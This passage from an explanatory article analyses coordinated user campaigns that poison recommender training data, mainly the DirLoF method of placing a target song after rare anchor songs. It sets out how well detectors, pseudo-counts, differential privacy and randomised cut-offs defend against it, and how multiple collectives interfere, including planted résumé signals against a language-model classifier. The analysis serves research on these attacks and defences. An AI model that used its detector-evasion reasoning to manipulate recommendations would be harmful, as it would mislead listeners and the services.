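*IndirectAD* tested the fraud detector on its fake book buyers and found an AUC of at most 0.22, so the detector usually rated fake accounts as less suspicious than real ones. Reversing its ranking would give an AUC of at least 0.78, but a service would only know to do that if it already had confirmed examples of the attack. A simpler detector, which scores each account by how often its pairs of items occur together in the whole dataset, reached 0.72 with ten fake accounts and 0.67 with five. At 0.72, an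 average of 28% of real readers, or about 6,000 out of 22,000, look more suspicious than a fake account.

*IndirectAD* suggests that services watch for items that suddenly start to occur together, especially rare ones. This check suits attacks in which several accounts repeat the same pair. It would do little against DirLoF, because each of its pairs occurs only once, and most pairs of songs in the data occur for only one user anyway.

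### Asking for more evidence in rare contexts

If a service can't identify the edits, it can try to make them less effective. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner leave the firm's defences to future work, so most of the options are plausible but untested against placement by real users.

A service could pretend that every anchor had occurred a fixed number of extra times, followed by other songs in proportion to their overall popularity. Statisticians call these invented observations pseudo-counts. In the earlier example, the anchor occurs in five playlists and the target follows it in one. A new song receives almost none of the pseudo-counts, so adding k of them lowers its share after the anchor from 1/5 to about 1/(5 + k), or 4% when k = 20. For an anchor with 40,000 occurrences, 20 more make almost no difference, and a target inserted after it 40 times keeps its share of about 0.1%.

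A legitimate new song gets the same treatment. Suppose one in five listeners really want to hear it after this anchor. The table shows its estimated share as the anchor appears in more playlists.

| Pseudo-counts | Follows in 1 of 5 | Follows in 10 of 50 | Follows in 100 of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 4.0% | 14.3% | 19.2% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| 995 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 6.7% |

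When the anchor is in only five playlists, the planted song and the honest one look identical. If the anchor becomes more popular, the honest song recovers, while a single planted insertion matters less and less. But many anchors will never reach 50 playlists, so songs that suit a small audience may never recover. Removing the rare anchor's advantage completely takes 995 pseudo-counts, which leaves even a song that follows its anchor 100 times in 500 with only a third of its true share.

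The target's share also falls much faster than its rank. Five songs, including the target, have one real occurrence each after the rare anchor. A hit that fills 0.07% of all playlist entries gets only about 0.014 of the 20 pseudo-counts, so the target still ranks among the first five. A few pseudo-counts would change the estimate without changing what listeners see. To push the target off a list of 71, at least 67 other songs would need one pseudo-count or more each, and the service would probably have to take these from what follows similar songs rather than from overall popularity.

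Deezer's model doesn't keep counts, but some training settings also limit what it learns from few examples. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner varied these settings in the closest thing to a test of a defence. Neither stronger weight decay nor more dropout noticeably weakened DirLoF, but stopping after one pass through the data nearly eliminated its effect. They don't report how accurate that model was, and a model that has learned nothing about rare contexts presumably also makes poor recommendations to people who listen to rare songs.

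A blunter option is to remove rare tracks before training, such as those with fewer than ten listeners. But a track inserted after one of a song's ten occurrences would still make up 10% of the tracks that follow that song, and the model could no longer recommend the removed tracks.

### Limiting the weight of a group

A cap on how much each account contributes would stop someone who uses a single account to control hundreds of playlists, but not a collective whose members each change one playlist.

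Differentially private training is stricter. It limits how far each person's data can move the model and adds random noise, so that the finished model reveals very little about whether any one person took part. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, cite earlier work that found this training can impede collective action. Their own framework covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and they don't test it on recommenders.

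By this definition, the protection weakens as a group grows. If the method has strength ε, one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, and m people's data by at most e^(mε). With ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.1 for one person and 2.7 for ten. For 200 people it is about 485 million, so the guarantee is meaningless for even the smallest group in the main DirLoF comparison. The added noise may still hinder that group, but this isn't guaranteed.

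The same limit applies to honest listeners. If five fans add a new song to their playlists, the model can be at most 1.65 times as likely to recommend it to a given listener as it would be if none of them had. A song nobody has heard of starts with almost no chance of being recommended, so even the maximum increase leaves its chance very small.

### Randomising near the cut-off

A service could also make the cutoff less abrupt. Suppose it shows 71 songs but fills the last ten places by drawing at random from the twenty songs ranked 62nd to 81st, so each of the twenty has a 50% chance of appearing. A target that climbs from 72nd to 71st then gains nothing, whereas a fixed cutoff would have taken it from no exposure to a guaranteed place. But a target that climbs from 85th to 80th now gets onto half of the lists, when a fixed cutoff would have kept it off all of them.

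Randomising therefore moves the reward and spreads it out. It would hurt a campaign that ends just above the old cut-off and help one that ends just below it. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner always used a sharp cut-off and don't report where on the lists DirLoF's target stood, so we don't know how randomising would affect their results. Randomising would hardly affect the attacks on generative recommenders, where most of the gain was already in the top three places.

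This defence is unusual in that it could benefit niche songs, since many of them may sit just below the cut-off. However, it makes the last places on the list slightly less accurate, and the songs that used to hold those places lose half their exposure.

### Relying less on the latest song

In *Multi-Item-Query Attention for Stable Sequential Recommendation*, Xu, Zhu and Ng (2025) changed attention so that one odd item at the end of a history matters less. In SASRec, the latest item alone determines how much weight attention gives to each item in the history. Their version computes the weights several times, once from each of the last few items, and combines the results.

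On MovieLens 1M, using the last ten items raised the share of tests with the right answer in the top ten from 15.7% to 17.9%. Every published share for that dataset is a multiple of 0.1%, which suggests there were about 1,000 test users. That is too few to be sure of such a small gain. On Amazon beauty products, where the average history has fewer than eight items, the same change cut the share from 2.67% to 0.21%. Xu and colleagues recommend using about a tenth of the average history.

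For the Spotify playlists, a tenth would be about seven songs, which is more than the model received from the average test playlist. People who have just started a playlist might therefore get worse suggestions. Listeners who have just moved on to an obscure style might too, because their earlier songs would keep more of their influence.

Xu and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test any attacks. Their method might weaken DirLoF by making the rare anchor count less and the more common songs before it count more. However, it keeps the direct link that, according to Kozaki and colleagues, gives the last item much of its influence.

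### Training for robustness

*IndirectAD* also discusses adversarial training, in which developers deliberately disturb the model's embeddings during training so that it learns to score the right item above the wrong ones despite the disturbance. If the right song scores 1.85 and a wrong one 1.80, a disturbance of 0.1 can reverse their order, so training widens the gap.

Adversarial training makes rankings steadier, but it treats planted examples as right answers too, so it could teach the model to recommend the target after its anchor by a wider margin. It might still help if a handful of examples is too few to build that margin, but then honest songs with equally few examples would also lose out. *IndirectAD* leaves testing against small attacks to future work, and the methods it describes are for recommenders that ignore order. Zhang and colleagues also leave a systematic study of defences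 for generative recommenders to others.

### Several groups at once

Fans of different artists could easily run campaigns at the same time. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, tested such a situation with a language model that predicts suitable jobs from résumés. Each group's members planted a signal in their résumés and changed the job label to one the group had chosen. Alone, each group got the model to assign its label to nearly every résumé with its signal. When both acted, the success rate could fall to about 25%. The groups interfered with each other when they used the same signal for different jobs, and in one case even when their signals differed.

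Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, explain this with a bound. For a classifier that fits its training data perfectly, the first group's success is at least:

1 − (α₂/α₁) × P₂ × Δ₂ − ((1 − α₁ − α₂)/α₁) × P₀ × Δ₀

Here α₁ and α₂ are the groups' shares of the data. P₂ is how often the first group's signal occurs in the second group's data, and Δ₂ is how strongly that data favours a different label for that signal. P₀ and Δ₀ are the same quantities for everyone else's data.

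Suppose each group holds 1% of the data, the signal occurs in 0.1% of other people's data, and both Δ values are 1. If the second group never uses the signal, the first is guaranteed 90% success. The guarantee falls to 65% if a quarter of the second group's data contains the signal, and disappears if all of it does. A common signal can weaken the guarantee almost as much as a rival can. If the signal occurs in 1% of other people's data, the guarantee is only 2% even without competition. This supports the logic of DirLoF, in which the rare context serves as the signal and the target as the label.

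*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends such bounds to any number of groups and finds that agreement on aims matters as well as size. Battiloro and colleagues work out three cases for groups of equal size. Suppose four groups together hold 2% of the data, and a signal needs 1% of the data behind it to overcome the resistance from everyone else. If all four want the same label for the same signal, they count as one group of 2% and succeed. If each uses its own signal, each has only 0.5% and success is no longer guaranteed. If they want different labels for the same signal, they cancel each other out, however much data they hold in total.

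In simulations of four groups with 40% of the data, the average guaranteed success was 0.97 for groups of similar size that agreed on a label and close to zero for those that didn't. These are lower bounds, so a group may do better.

### Why lists leave more room than labels

Two targets can both appear after the same anchor because a recommendation list has many places, whereas a classifier gives each input one label, so only one group can win. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this by giving several targets the same anchor. On MicroLens, the average gain in top-ten lists fell from 23.2 percentage points to 20.1. That is a much smaller loss than in the résumé experiments, although a single attacker planned all the placements and the anchors were popular.

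Separate campaigns might win more places in total than one large one. In the Deezer experiments, a DirLoF collective with 0.2% of playlists reached 215 test lists, but two groups of 0.1% promoting different songs would win 328 places between them if they didn't interfere with each other. Splitting an InClust collective, by contrast, could leave both halves with nothing, because InClust has little effect below 0.1%.

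Karan, Karahalios and colleagues also simulated two groups that raise or lower the ratings of particular films. They controlled how similar the members' tastes were by drawing more or fewer of them from one cluster of users. Groups between the most uniform and the most mixed did best, but a group's size mattered more than its make-up. The random collectives in the Deezer experiments may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for real fan groups, although changing a rating doesn't involve choosing where to place an item in a sequence.

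### Members who make mistakes

Real groups also contain people who misread the instructions. *Sync or Sink* tested this with 20,000 training résumés. Members were supposed to insert a certain character every 20 words, but some used the wrong character and a random job label. As their share rose, the success of a group with 0.5% of the résumés fell from nearly 100% to below 60%.

A well-organised group with 0.25% of the résumés, in which 10% of members made mistakes, beat a group with 0.5% in which 40% did. The smaller group had about 45 correct résumés and the larger had about 60, so the 40 or so members of the larger group who made mistakes must have done active harm, probably by attaching similar-looking signals to other jobs. When members got only the character wrong and the label right, groups with 0.5% or more of the résumés lost little effectiveness.

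Mistakes in a playlist campaign would probably do less damage. A member who puts the target in the wrong place still adds the right song, and random placement is mostly ineffective rather than harmful. Adding a different recording of the song would be a more serious mistake. If the service treats the single and the album version as separate tracks, the campaign's placements are split between them.

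### Would rare contexts stay useful?

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner simulated one collective at a time and left long-run dynamics to future work, so we can only infer what would happen if many groups used DirLoF.

Direct collisions would be rare at first. Suppose ten random groups each hold 0.1% of playlists, and one of them uses an anchor that occurs in five playlists. The chance that another group holds any of the other four is about 3.5%. With 100 groups, it rises to 34%. Even if two groups did use the same anchor, each target would follow it in one of the five playlists, and both could be among the first five suggestions.

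The more likely bottleneck is in the playlists that the collectives never touch, where nearly all of DirLoF's recommendations appear. If the model learns to recommend the targets after rare songs in general, every group competes for the same playlists. About 170 of the 10,000 test playlists should end on a song that is missing from the training data, which gives about 12,000 places at 71 per playlist. About 70 groups that each expected to reach 164 playlists would need nearly all of these places, and the cut-off would start to rise long before they were filled. If the effect follows musical style instead, folk and hip-hop campaigns would rarely compete, and rare contexts would stay useful for longer.

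The groups would come into conflict sooner if some fans supported several artists. Two campaigns that reach the same playlist would both pick its rarest song as the anchor, but only one target song can come directly after it. The other would have to follow the rival's target, which hundreds of playlists already contain.
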